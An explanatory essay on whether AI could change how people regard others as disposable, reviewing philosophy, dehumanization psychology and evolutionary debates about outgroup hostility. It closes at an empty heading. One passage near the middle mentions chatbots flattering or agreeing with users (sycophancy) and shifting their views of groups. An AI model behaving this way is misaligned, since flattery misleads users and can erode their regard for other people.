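# Whether AI development can shape human moral attitudes toward other people

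## What does it mean to regard some people as disposable?

A moral attitude toward other people is a lasting disposition to give their interests more weight, less weight or none when judging and acting. Philosophers have argued for centuries about which attitudes people should have, while social psychologists study the attitudes people do have. The mass killings during and after the Second World War shaped much of the early psychological research. AI has become part of the subject only recently. People now ask AI systems for advice about their families and colleagues, employers use them to sort applicants and direct staff, and some firms hope to need fewer staff. These developments raise the question of whether AI changes how people regard one another.

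To regard a person or group as disposable is to see them as expendable, so that losing or harming them matters little or not at all. If human nature fixes this attitude, AI can at most make it easier or harder to act on. But the people who build AI may already be changing the attitude itself, whether they mean to or not, if technology and institutions can change it. Some of them use the phrase "pro-human AI", usually to mean AI that serves people rather than replacing them. The phrase can also cover AI that does not weaken people's regard for one another, and building such AI requires a fairly exact idea of what a lack of regard looks like.

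### Disposability and its neighbors

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives the standard account of what is wrong with using another person. Its formula of humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" leaves room for ordinary exchanges, as when a passenger uses a taxi driver to get to the airport and the driver uses the passenger to pay the rent. Both have agreed to the deal, but each still owes the other something beyond it. If the driver has a heart attack, the passenger may not leave him and hail another cab. Kant also distinguished price from dignity. Something with a price has an equivalent, so its owner can replace it and be no worse off, but a person has dignity and no equivalent. To regard someone as disposable is to treat them as if they had a price instead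 of dignity, and to set that price close to nothing.

Someone who regards other people as disposable knows the facts about them but gives those facts no weight. This attitude is often confused with hatred. Both can lead to terrible acts, but a man who hates his rival thinks about him constantly and may spend money to see him suffer, while a man who finds him disposable would spend nothing on him either way. Prejudice is an unfavorable judgment of people as members of a group, and it is also distinct from disposability. A landlord may dislike the immigrant family upstairs and still break down the door to save them from a fire, while a plantation household could be fond of a cook whom it would sell after a bad harvest. Indifference is the closest of these attitudes to disposability. But a woman who rarely thinks about strangers on another continent may still say immediately, if asked, that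 killing one of them to save a little money would be monstrous. More facts can cure that kind of indifference, but someone who regards the strangers as disposable already has the facts.

It is hard to tell whether someone regards others as disposable when a decent person might have done the same thing. A general who orders an assault knows that some of his soldiers will die, but we can't tell from the order alone how he regards them. Better evidence is whether he looked for a route that would kill fewer, whether he would have called off the attack if there had been less to gain, and whether he thinks he owes the dead anything. Much the same is true of an employer who lays off a fifth of her staff. If she would have given up some profit to keep them, she is treating them as a means to an end, but their loss still matters to her. If she considered only the savings, she has treated them as disposable,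 even if she paid the severance the law required.

The slaveholder is a harder case because he seems to fall outside the definition. A planter who had paid a high price for a field hand would have counted the man's death as a serious loss, but only to himself, as with the death of a horse. So the definition must also require that the loss matter for the victim's own sake. Otherwise, the planter would not count as regarding the man as disposable, simply because the man had been expensive.

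In *Disposable People* (1999), Kevin Bales, a sociologist of modern slavery, described how slaveholders treat people as disposable when they can acquire them cheaply. He contrasted the old slavery, in which owners held legal title to expensive people and kept them for life, with the forms he found in places like Brazilian charcoal camps and Pakistani brick kilns. Poverty and population growth had created a large supply of people whom slaveholders could acquire cheaply, through a debt or a false promise of work. These slaveholders avoided legal ownership because it brought responsibilities. They used threats to hold people for as long as they were profitable and threw them out when they fell ill.

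The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman wrote in *Wasted Lives* (2004) about people whom nobody even wants to exploit. He argued that modern societies produce redundant people as a by-product, because every new social order defines some people as out of place and every economic advance destroys some people's livelihoods. In his account, calling a worker "unemployed" implies that there ought to be a job for him, whereas calling him "redundant" implies that things would go on just as well without him.

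### Attitude, norm and behavior

Bauman's redundant worker may never have met anyone who despised him. His case shows why it helps to distinguish what people privately think and feel, what they believe the rest of their group thinks, and what they do. Psychologists call the second a social norm, which they define as people's beliefs about what others in their group do and approve of. Those beliefs can be wrong about what the others privately think. A foreman may have no regard for the migrants on his site but treat them correctly because his crew would not tolerate anything else. Another may feel bad about the migrants but work them to exhaustion because he assumes everyone in the trade does. A film or a chatbot might change any one of the three without changing the other two, so researchers who measure a change in one can't assume the others changed as well.

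Researchers usually measure private attitudes with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a person or group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The philosopher Ben Phillips used one in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human* to measure attitudes toward a fictional man called William. Participants gave him 67 degrees on average if the story made him morally perfect, 59 if he sometimes lied or cheated but meant well, and 12 if he was evil. The thermometer is quick and gives sensible answers, but it measures liking, which is a poor guide to whether one person would sell another, as the plantation cook shows.

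*The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) used a harsher measure. It showed Americans the familiar row of five silhouettes that runs from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human, and asked them to place the average member of various groups on it with a slider, scored from 0 to 100. A group's dehumanization score is how far below the rater's own group it was placed. In the first study, 172 participants rated Europeans and Japanese about level with Americans, but Arabs 10.6 points lower and Muslims 14.0 points lower.

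The instructions for the task told people that some humans "seem no different than lower animals", which may have encouraged them to rate some groups low. So the researchers showed another 96 Americans the picture without that wording. The average ratings were almost the same, at 91 for Americans and 78 for Muslims. Individual ratings of Muslims in that sample had a standard deviation of 31 points, so people disagreed a lot. In later studies, dehumanization scores rose right after real attacks, such as the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and predicted support for torture and retaliation. People with higher scores also tended to agree more that superior groups should dominate inferior ones.

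It is less clear what people mean when they move the slider. The scale's inventors concede, in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Conversation With Nour Kteily and Emile Bruneau*, that the picture gets evolution wrong, but defend it as a way to capture what ordinary people think of as advancement. Bruneau (2018) thought most people probably use the scale metaphorically, to say that one group is superior to another. Used that way, the scale measures rank. Low rank and disposability often go together, but a household can rank a servant low and still grieve if he dies.

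To measure norms, researchers instead ask people to guess how others in their group answered, sometimes paying them a small amount for correct guesses, and compare the guesses with the real answers.

Behavior is harder to measure. Economic games use real money. In the simplest, the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much, if any, to give a stranger, and the experimenter varies who the stranger is. Games come closest to measuring disposability when a player can profit from somebody else's loss, because the sum the player accepts is then a price on that person's harm. Outside the laboratory, researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or count who stops to help. Field behavior matters most, but it seldom reveals a motive. *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) points out that Britain's best-known animal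 charity receives far more in donations than Shelter, its best-known charity for the homeless, yet hardly anyone would infer that the British rank dogs above people. There is also less evidence about behavior than one would hope. When Kteily's group reviewed work on one popular measure of subtle dehumanization, they knew of only one study that linked it to behavior, which was self-reported volunteering after Hurricane Katrina.

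Experiments that try to change attitudes usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Suppose people who have watched a film about refugees give refugees an average rating of 55 degrees on the thermometer, people who have not watched it give an average of 50, and the standard deviation is 25. Then d is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person who saw the film will give the warmer rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the film had no effect. (With bell-shaped scores, the chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.) The chance rises to 64% at d = 0.5 and 71% at d = 0.8. A shift of 0.2 would be too small to notice in a friend, but it could matter across a country if it lasted.

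### Whether disregard requires dehumanization

Many psychologists think that people cannot easily disregard someone they see as a fellow human. On this view, people first dehumanize others, perceiving or treating them as lacking qualities thought to make someone fully human, and then disregard them. In one of the most influential versions, Nick Haslam distinguishes two forms of dehumanization. Animalistic dehumanization is denying others the traits that separate humans from animals, such as civility, refinement, rationality and maturity. Mechanistic dehumanization is denying them the traits that separate humans from machines, such as warmth, emotional responsiveness and depth. Kteily and colleagues describe a study in which Italian participants denied Haitians the first set of traits and Japanese people the second. Each perception was associated with less willingness to help that country's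 earthquake victims.

Other researchers leave traits aside and study mind perception, which is how much capacity to plan and act (agency) and to feel (experience) someone attributes to a person or thing. The study that bears most directly on disposability, *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017), takes this approach and separates two kinds of violence. In instrumental violence, the perpetrator has no particular wish to hurt the victim but knowingly does so to get something else. In moral violence, the perpetrator hurts the victim because he thinks the victim deserves it. Rai and his colleagues expected that seeing less of a mind in the victim would increase only instrumental violence, because someone who wants to punish wants a victim who can feel the pain and understand what it is for.

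In one attitude survey, among people who rated sweatshop workers and laboratory animals, those who saw less mind in them approved more of sweatshop goods and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39 between perceived mind and approval). Among people who rated murderers and enemy soldiers, there was no link between perceived mind and approval of executing or killing them (−0.01). A second survey, of 101 people, held the practice constant by asking everyone about drone strikes. Half heard about strikes that also killed Iraqi civilians, and those who saw less mind in the civilians approved more of the strikes (−0.34). The other half heard about strikes that killed ISIS terrorists, and how much mind they saw in the terrorists made no reliable difference to their approval.

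In the next experiment, 363 people imagined that they could break a stranger's thumb anonymously. Some would get $2 million for it, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The stranger was described either as just "a man" or as John, 29, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. On a seven-point scale, willingness to break the thumb for money averaged 4.64 for the "man" and 3.90 for John (d ≈ 0.33). When the stranger was a recruiter, the description made little difference (4.04 and 4.13). This is the only one of the five studies that varied how human the victim seemed, but its evidence is weaker than these averages suggest, because the test of whether the description's effect differed between the two motives fell short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.086).

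The remaining two experiments tested the reverse, whether imagining harm to someone changes how people perceive his mind. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 credited him with less of a mind than people who imagined no harm (3.91 against 4.46 on a five-point scale). People who imagined pricking an evil stranger as a punishment did not credit him with less, and if he was asleep, and so seemed to have little mind to begin with, they credited him with more. The money result is hard to reconcile with the view that dehumanization must come before harm. At least some of the time, people seem to decide to harm someone for money and then see him as having less of a mind.

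These results come from questionnaires about imagined harm, answered by American internet workers who earned 25 cents per questionnaire. FORRT, an online project that tracks replications, lists one replication, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and records it as successful. Katrina Fincher and two of the Ascent scale's inventors objected that dehumanization involves more than overlooking minds. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) defended their narrow definition and noted that their critics accepted the main point about gain, which is that seeing less mind in victims breeds apathy, and apathy makes it easier to harm them for profit. Rai and colleagues also apply their argument to bystanders, suggesting that when Nazi propagandists compared Jews to rats, the comparison may have done little to increase Nazi officials' hatred but much to dull the German public's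 sympathy. The public's loss of sympathy, rather than the officials' hatred, looks like regarding people as disposable.

A tougher objection is that the scales do not measure the denial of humanity at all. Over argues that people who compare their victims to vermin also accuse them of things only humans can do. Nazi writers called Jews parasites, but also swindlers, traitors and plotters for world domination. She takes a related point from the philosopher Kate Manne, that perpetrators humiliate their victims and kill some in public to warn the rest, which would be senseless if they really thought they were dealing with animals. Ranking below the human does not guarantee bad treatment either, since people dote on pandas and on babies, who have none of Haslam's refinement or maturity. Over thinks animal talk mostly works as a compact insult. "Louse" conveys that a group is threatening, contaminating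 and low in status.

Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) tested part of this in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*. They noticed that nearly all the traits on Haslam's lists are desirable, so they asked people which of sixty good and bad traits set humans apart from other species. People judged "corrupt" to be as distinctively human as "cultured". Late in 2019 they had 130 people in Britain, some for leaving the European Union and some against, rate both camps on ten good and ten bad human traits. People credited their own side with more of the good traits and the other side with more of the bad ones. Averaged over all twenty, neither side came out as less human. The same people did place their opponents lower on the Ascent picture (d = 0.70), but the gap in liking was much bigger (d = 1.77). Paul Bloom, a psychologist, had a similar worry about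 Phillips's earlier work. If calling a man evil counts as dehumanizing him, then so does any sufficiently strong disapproval, and the word no longer describes anything beyond that disapproval.

Dehumanization researchers disputed Over's critique. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called her target a straw man. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, welcomed some of her suggestions but thought she had mostly attacked an exaggerated version of the field's claims. In a brain-imaging study, *Denying humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues had people rate ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats. Participants' brain responses differed between rating how much they dehumanized the groups and rating how much they disliked them. This counts against the idea that the Ascent scale is just another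 measure of dislike, though it does not settle what else the scale might measure.

Phillips gave the most careful reply, arguing that "human" has a biological sense and a normative one, and that in the normative sense a true human is someone deeply committed to good values. He asked 204 people to compare Michael, who has never done wrong, with William, who means well and sometimes fails. They rated Michael the more ideal human (76 to 56 out of 100) but William the truer one (84 to 65). In the thermometer study, likewise, participants felt slightly warmer toward the perfect man but rated him less of a true human. So when people say that someone is not a true human, they mean more than that they dislike him or that he falls short of an ideal.

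Phillips then asked 112 people about twelve groups, from firefighters to white supremacists, and about their own wish to harm them. With liking and idealness held constant, lower ratings of true humanness still predicted both the wish to attack a group and the wish to exclude or avoid it. This gives him a fair case against Bloom that dehumanization is something distinct. It is less clear that he has explained why some people are regarded as disposable. True humanness predicted the wish to attack about as well as liking did (standardized weights of −0.25 and −0.24), but it was the weakest of the three measures for exclusion and avoidance, where liking was more than twice as strong (−0.38 against −0.17). Seeing no good in someone "deep down" is also a way of condemning them, which is closer to hatred than to regarding them as disposable.

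The objection about dislike applies less to the research on mind perception. Rai and colleagues asked about the victims' capacity for anger and hatred as well as for love and compassion. In their first survey, people who approved of sweatshops and animal experiments attributed less of both kinds of emotion to the victims. Someone who merely disliked the victims would more likely have attributed extra hatred to them. However, this survey grouped workers with laboratory animals, and many people doubt that animals such as mice can feel hatred.

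People can regard others as disposable without dehumanizing them. In the drone survey, respondents rated the humanity of Iraqi civilians at 4.83 out of 5 on average, higher than that of the terrorists, and a correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in approval. Seeing a little less of a mind in people probably makes it easier to let them die for some other purpose. But a general can recognize that each of his soldiers has a complete inner life and still sacrifice them, and an employer can quickly forget her staff without thinking of them as animals or robots. A low score on the Ascent scale is therefore a warning sign, but what someone would give up to spare the people concerned is more direct evidence.

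AI could affect attitudes like these in four ways. A chatbot may change how a user sees a person or group through what it says, including when it agrees with the user or flatters them, which researchers call sycophancy. A machine that seems human may change how human other people seem by comparison. An AI system that stands between a decision-maker and the people affected may make it easier to harm them and to excuse the harm, which psychologists study as moral disengagement. And if AI does work that once required people, those who relied on these workers may lose one reason to care what happens to them.

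## Is the readiness to disregard outsiders fixed in human nature?

Many people doubt that AI, or anything else, can change how people regard outsiders. They may think the readiness to disregard outsiders is fixed in human nature, since favoring one's own group seems to occur in every human culture. "Fixed" can mean at least four things: that a trait is universal, occurring in every society; that it is innate, specified by genes before any learning; that it is hard to change; or that it is present in every environment, so that people show it however they grow up.

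Evidence that a trait is universal or innate does not show that it is hard to change, though people often treat it as if it does. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give the example of water fleas in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). Some species grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armor slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea without enemies does better without it. The capacity to grow armor is universal and innate in these species, yet a biologist can prevent the armor from growing by keeping predators out of the tank.

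There are other ways a trait can fit one of the four meanings but not another. Every society cooks, but people have to learn how. A learned trait can also be hard to change. Buchanan and Powell mention the honor culture of the American South, which they trace to herders who had to deter thieves by violence because no police force would. That culture has faded slowly, even though the South has long had police.

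### How hostility and self-sacrifice could have evolved together

Sacrifice for one's group is puzzling from an evolutionary point of view, because people who make sacrifices lose out to neighbors who enjoy the benefits without contributing. Hostility to strangers is also puzzling, because a hostile person may get killed and gives up the chance to trade with strangers, marry them or turn to them in a famine. Natural selection should have eliminated both traits. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) showed how sacrifice for the group and hostility to outsiders, a combination they call parochial altruism, could have survived by supporting each other.

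Their computer simulation has 20 groups, each with 26 members of the same generation. Everyone carries two imaginary genes. One makes a person altruistic or not, and the other makes them parochial or tolerant, which gives four types of people. A parochial altruist contributes to the group, is hostile to other groups and fights them. A tolerant altruist contributes and gets along with outsiders. A parochial nonaltruist is hostile but will not risk death for the group, and so never fights. A tolerant nonaltruist gets along with everybody and contributes nothing.

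Each altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit worth 0.02, which the whole group shares. His own share is less than 0.001, so he would do better to keep the 0.01. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person also gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group. The table gives the payoffs, where A is the proportion of altruists in a person's own group and T is the proportion of tolerant people in the other group.

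| Type | Payoff after a peaceful meeting | If A = 0.5 and T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | 0.02A − 0.01 | 0 |
| Parochial nonaltruist | 0.02A | 0.0100 |
| Tolerant altruist | 0.02A − 0.01 + 0.026T | 0.0208 |
| Tolerant nonaltruist | 0.02A + 0.026T | 0.0308 |

People with higher payoffs have more children. In peacetime, then, parochial altruists come last and tolerant nonaltruists gradually take over.

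War can reverse this. Each group meets another group once a generation, and the chance of a peaceful meeting is the tolerant proportion of one group multiplied by that of the other. Two groups that are each 80% tolerant have a 64% chance of peace. A hostile meeting does not always lead to war, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. The chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war is the difference between the two groups' proportions of parochial altruists. If they make up 60% of one group and 30% of the other, that chance is 30%, and a war kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger side wins, 75% of the surviving losers also die (2.5 times the difference of 0.3), and the winners' children take the empty places.

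Parochial altruism spreads when a group with many parochial altruists defeats a group with few and its children replace the defeated group. An individual fighter would still do better to stay out of the fight, even counting his share of the victory. Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread this way alone. Tolerant altruists do not fight, and free riders in their own group outbreed them. Parochial nonaltruists do not fight either, and they give up the gains from trade.

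Over thousands of generations, the simulated population spends most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, only 4% of people are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike one, about two-thirds of people are parochial altruists, about three-quarters of meetings are hostile, and war kills 3.6% of the population in each generation. That is less than a third of the death rate that Choi and Bowles take from archaeology and studies of hunter-gatherers, so their result does not depend on an implausibly violent past. Chance events sometimes shift the population from one condition to the other, and the change from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Parochial altruists become rarer if groups are larger or if more people move between them, because the groups then differ less from one another.

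Choi and Bowles say that they have shown only how a genetic predisposition to war might have evolved, if one exists, and that there is no evidence for the two genes in their model. The simulated people are born parochial or tolerant and cannot learn to be otherwise, so the model assumes that the attitude is fixed in each individual and can't be evidence that it is. Choi and Bowles add that drawing conclusions about people today would require including learning in the model, since teaching and chance experience can redirect or even override parochialism. The model also doesn't distinguish between hating outsiders and finding them disposable, because it represents hostile behavior but not the reasons for it.

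The model also depends on frequent war in the late Pleistocene (which ended roughly 10,000 years ago), and researchers disagree about whether there was any. In their review of the evidence, Buchanan and Powell note that neither human remains with embedded spear points nor cave paintings of battles survive from the time when morality is thought to have emerged. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly argues that hunters with spears were too dangerous to raid, and that war proper began only when farming produced a surplus and societies with distinct group identities. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks that cooperation came first and later made war possible. Buchanan and Powell find Kelly's assumptions questionable and side with those who believe that conflict shaped human morality, partly because group bias is so widespread today. That is reasonable, but if present-day bias is used as evidence of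 ancient war, that war cannot also be independent evidence that the bias is an adaptation.

### How little it takes to make an outsider

Psychologists have tested how little it takes for people to favor their own group. In 1971, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues in Bristol assigned schoolboys to two groups at random, but told them the groups were based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided points worth money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give himself any. On one scale, the choices ranged from 7 points for a boy in his own group and 1 for a boy in the other to 19 for his own and 25 for the other. The boys tended to favor their own group, and they often gave it fewer points than they could have so that it would stay ahead of the other.

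Later experiments with these "minimal groups" gave similar results. *Can race be erased?* (Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides, 2001) describes the behavior as remarkably easy to produce, even with groups that are temporary, anonymous and meaningless. This is good evidence that the readiness to divide people into "us" and "them" is widespread and takes hardly any learning, but poor evidence that people readily regard outsiders as disposable. The boys were sharing out small rewards, and giving a stranger a few pennies less doesn't show indifference to whether he lives. Buchanan and Powell point out that hostility to outsiders varies more between cultures than favoritism toward insiders does.

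The boys' outsiders had become outsiders within the past hour, but race looks much less flexible. By 2001 many psychologists believed that people automatically register the race, sex and age of anyone they meet, and researchers had spent two decades failing to find conditions in which people ignore race. Kurzban and his colleagues doubted that evolution could have equipped people to notice race in particular. Early hunter-gatherers traveled on foot and seldom moved more than about 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone who looked as if they belonged to a different race. They would, however, have needed to keep track of who was allied with whom. On this view, people notice race only because it helps them guess at alliances in a divided society.

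To test this, the researchers told students in California that they would see members of two basketball teams who had been in a fight the season before. The students saw photographs of eight men, each paired in turn with three hostile remarks from an argument between the teams, such as "you were the ones that started the fight". Each team had two white and two black players. After a minute of another task, the students unexpectedly had to say which man had made each remark, and they made many mistakes. The researchers were interested in these mistakes because people tend to confuse individuals they have put in the same category. A student who had sorted the men by team would mix up teammates more often than opponents, and a student who had sorted by race would mix up men of the same race.

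When all the men wore the same shirt and only the remarks showed who was on which team, the 55 students sorted the men mostly by race. The effect size, r, which runs from 0 to 1 here, was 0.67 for race and 0.31 for team. Another 52 students saw the same men with one team in gray shirts and the other in yellow. The effect of team rose to 0.79 and the effect of race fell to 0.49. With photographs of different men, adding the shirt colors reduced the effect of race from 0.57 to 0.15, which was too small to distinguish from zero. These changes appeared after the students had looked at the men for less than four minutes.

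Limited attention does not explain the effect of the colored shirts. When the researchers replaced the black men with white women, the students sorted people by sex (0.91 with identical shirts and 0.84 with colored ones) far more strongly than they had by race, and they still noticed the teams just as well.

The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. An effect that does not show up among 52 students may be small rather than absent. The evidence for a drop with the first set of photographs was also weak, since it passed the usual threshold only because the researchers used a one-sided test (P = 0.035). The evidence from the second set was clearer (P = 0.004). A follow-up study succeeded, but it was partly by the same researchers. *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* (Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby, 2014) found that people also sort others less by race when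 they see members of different races cooperating peacefully, even without team colors or a common enemy. These signs of cooperation had no effect on sorting by sex.

All of these experiments measured which people the participants confused in memory. Someone can stop sorting people by race for a few minutes without coming to care more about them, and nobody checked whether the students would have treated the men differently afterward. The students also replaced one division with another. The results suggest that it is easy to change who counts as an outsider, at least briefly, but they don't show whether people can stop treating anyone as an outsider.

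### The argument that evolution limits morality

Some writers think evolution has left people unable to overcome their readiness to disregard outsiders. Buchanan and Powell call these writers "evoconservatives" and set out their argument in order to reject it.

1. Human nature limits how far morality can progress.
2. Human nature is a product of evolution.
3. The moral capacities that evolved strongly favor moralities that confine concern to one's own group.
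4. Culture can do little to alter this tendency.
5. Moralities that include everyone are therefore out of reach or will not last, and attempts to build institutions on them will fail and may ruin moral practices that work.

Premise 3 contains most of the science and rests on a separate argument. People cooperate reliably in groups of non-relatives only if somebody punishes cheats. People who punish are at a disadvantage to people who leave it to others, so the habit could have evolved only if groups with many punishers regularly defeated groups with few. That would have required frequent and deadly conflict. Anyone who worried about the enemy's welfare would then have weakened their own side. On this account, morality developed for use within the group, and natural selection worked against kindness to strangers.

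Buchanan and Powell assembled the argument from several writers, some of whom they find vague. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner doubt that international law can be based on concern for all humanity, because people should not be expected to be altruistic toward those who are physically and culturally distant. The philosopher Stephen Asma holds that moral emotions cannot extend to every stranger. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt writes that parochial love, meaning love within groups, "may be the most we can accomplish".

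Haidt may well be right about love, but as Buchanan and Powell reply, his point limits morality only if people have to love someone to treat him well. A border guard may feel nothing for refugees and still give them water, because the rules require it or he thinks they have a right to it. The evolutionary explanation is mainly about private feeling, and the guard's behavior does not depend on that feeling.

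The conclusion is also ambiguous between claims of very different strength. It could mean that inclusive morality is never more than talk, that it cannot last, that it has already gone as far as it can, or merely that it will meet resistance. Buchanan and Powell accept the last of these with some qualifications, but expecting resistance is not enough to predict which reforms will fail. The claim that inclusive morality is only talk is hard to reconcile with the fact that many people now accept limits on how they may treat animals, which can neither return a favor nor take revenge.

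The argument seems to me weakest at premise 4.

Even if the tendency to exclude outsiders is universal, innate and an adaptation to war, it may still develop only in some environments, as the water flea's armor does. Premise 4 needs evidence that the tendency appears in every environment, and the story about ancient war is not evidence of that.

### Exclusion as a conditional response

Buchanan and Powell propose that humans evolved a disposition to exclude outsiders that appears only in some environments. In their account, it develops when people grow up among signs that once accompanied danger from other groups, such as violence, infectious disease and competition for scarce food. Where those signs are missing, people can become more inclusive, though nothing guarantees that they will. Buchanan and Powell first compare the mechanism to a switch, then suggest that a dial is a closer comparison,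 since moralities can be more or less inclusive.

They argue that selection would have favored such flexibility. Hunter-gatherers married into other groups, made military alliances with them and traded over long distances. A group that was hostile to every stranger would have lost these benefits, while one that trusted every stranger would sometimes have been wiped out. Choi and Bowles's simulation leaves out people who can be tolerant toward a friendly group and parochial toward a dangerous one, but they would plausibly have done better than people who were always tolerant or always parochial.

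The evidence from living people is suggestive. Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found that populations with more infectious disease tend to be more ethnocentric and more wary of foreigners. However, countries with more disease also tend to be poorer and have weaker governments, so the correlation can't show that disease is the cause. Buchanan and Powell also cite experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum with a stranger and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets made much fairer offers than people from societies without them. This is good evidence that treatment of strangers varies with the environment, but markets are not a threat cue. People may have learned the norms that trade requires without any evolved switch being involved.

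Buchanan and Powell say that their case against the evoconservatives requires only that people be able to respond in both ways, whether or not that ability is itself an adaptation. Their case could therefore hold even if they are wrong about the switch. The variation between societies is much better evidence for the ability than for the switch.

Buchanan and Powell conclude from their theory that inclusive morality is a luxury good. It spreads and lasts only where people are fairly safe, healthy and prosperous, and they expect it to erode if harsh conditions return or if enough people believe that such conditions have returned. Leaders who gain from that belief have a reason to spread it.

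The philosopher Hanno Sauer argues that if people become inclusive only in comfortable conditions, then conservatives were right that human psychology limits what is feasible, and inclusive morality is unrealistic exactly where it matters. He has a point about places that are now poor and violent. But the conservative argument requires a limit that nothing can lift, not one that clinics, courts and food can lift.

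Other critics, who favor changing human motivation by biomedical means, accept the theory but deny that it explains inclusive morality in the full sense. If altruism evolved for the benefit of the group, a safer environment might make people willing to deal with outsiders without making them care about outsiders for their own sake. Buchanan and Powell concede that prehistoric groups probably dealt with each other out of self-interest. They fill the gap with what they call open-ended normativity, the capacity to state the norms one has been following, criticize them and revise them. This may well be how some people came to think that strangers matter. But then reasoning and argument explain much of the change, and the switch explains only when people are calm enough to listen.

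The difference matters a great deal for disposability. A merchant who needs a foreign supplier alive has a reason to protect him, as a planter had a reason to protect an expensive field hand, but only while doing so is profitable. Threat is also an odd explanation for why people treat many others as disposable, since nobody fears sweatshop workers, for example. The slaveholders Kevin Bales described sold goods in functioning markets and threw out sick laborers to save money. Buchanan and Powell's theory explains fear and hostility better than it explains disregarding people for profit.

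The theory is also hard to test because it counts a mistaken belief in danger as a trigger. A defender can explain cruelty in a rich and peaceful country by saying that people there felt threatened. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure how threatened people feel before their regard for outsiders changes, and look for cases in which the feeling rises but exclusion does not.

### Whether culture can change people fast enough

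The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *Unfit for the Future?* (2012), share much of the conservatives' diagnosis but draw the opposite lesson. They argue that technology now lets people affect the whole world and the distant future, but moral psychology has not kept up. They think moral education and social reform alone are unlikely to close this gap in time to avert disaster, so we probably need to explore biomedical ways of changing moral motivation, which they call moral bioenhancement.

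Their reasons are partly evolutionary. In *Unfit for the future*, a short article with nearly the same title as the book, Savulescu and Persson (2012) write that for most of human history people lived in small, close-knit groups that sometimes competed for resources, and that human moral dispositions suit that life. According to *Moral Enhancement*, the version in Philosophy Now, people as a result focus on the near future and their own circle, and can empathize with only a few individuals at once. These dispositions did little harm when nobody could injure more than a few neighbors, but they are dangerous in an age of climate change and weapons with global reach.

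So Persson and Savulescu need not believe that culture is powerless. Their argument depends on time being short, and it could succeed even if Buchanan and Powell are right that attitudes change with circumstances. It fails if culture can work fast enough, or if biomedical methods would be even slower. New treatments usually make slow progress at first, and this one would have to reach a large share of humanity to do what its advocates want.

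A drug that strengthened ordinary fellow feeling might also make outsiders worse off. Buchanan and Powell cite studies in which oxytocin, a hormone that affects empathy, made people more altruistic toward their own group but also more inclined to exclude others, especially when groups were competing. They argue that other routes to moral progress are adequate and that bioenhancement is unpromising given its likely costs and risks. Joao Fabiano's *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress? Why not both?* suggests pursuing bioenhancement alongside those other routes.

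### What each view predicts if the environment changes

Suppose the people of two poor districts have long despised each other. The government builds a clinic, a market and a police post between the districts, and hires mixed crews from both to dig an irrigation canal. An evoconservative would expect people to trade and keep the peace while the police are there, but would also expect their private opinions of each other to hardly change and the old hostility to return once the police left.

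Choi and Bowles's model implies nothing about the people who dig the canal, since their genes stay the same. If families began to move between the districts, parochial altruists should become rarer, but only over many generations. The work of Kurzban and his colleagues implies that, within a day or so, diggers who depend on their crew should start to notice one another's crew more than one another's district. If the crews became rivals, though, the diggers would come to see the other crews as outsiders.

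Persson and Savulescu could accept that relations between the districts would improve, but they would doubt that the improvement would extend to people the diggers never meet, or that governments could repeat the project everywhere in time to deal with global dangers.

Buchanan and Powell would expect the largest change in children who grow up after the clinic and the market open, and a slower one in their parents, who learned their norms in harder times. They would expect people to care about the other district for its own sake only if they could also question those norms openly. They would expect a rumor that the other district was spreading disease to undo much of the progress, even if the clinic had found no cases.

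## How have past technologies and institutions changed regard for other people?

Some past changes resemble a rougher version of the imagined canal experiment in those two districts. Farmers took up new tools, television reached some villages years before others, and legislators changed the rules about who could hold office. Where geography or chance decided who got the new thing first, researchers can compare those people with similar people who got it later or never did. They call this a natural experiment.

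Comparing villages with and without television shows its effect only if chance determined which villages got it first. If those villages were already more liberal, researchers will mistake their existing opinions for an effect of television. The comparison also misses effects that reach every village. If a broadcast persuades a government to change its laws, for example, life changes even in villages with no reception, so comparing villages won't reveal that effect. Even a sound result doesn't show why people changed, or whether people elsewhere would have changed in the same way.

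### How a tool can change a moral attitude

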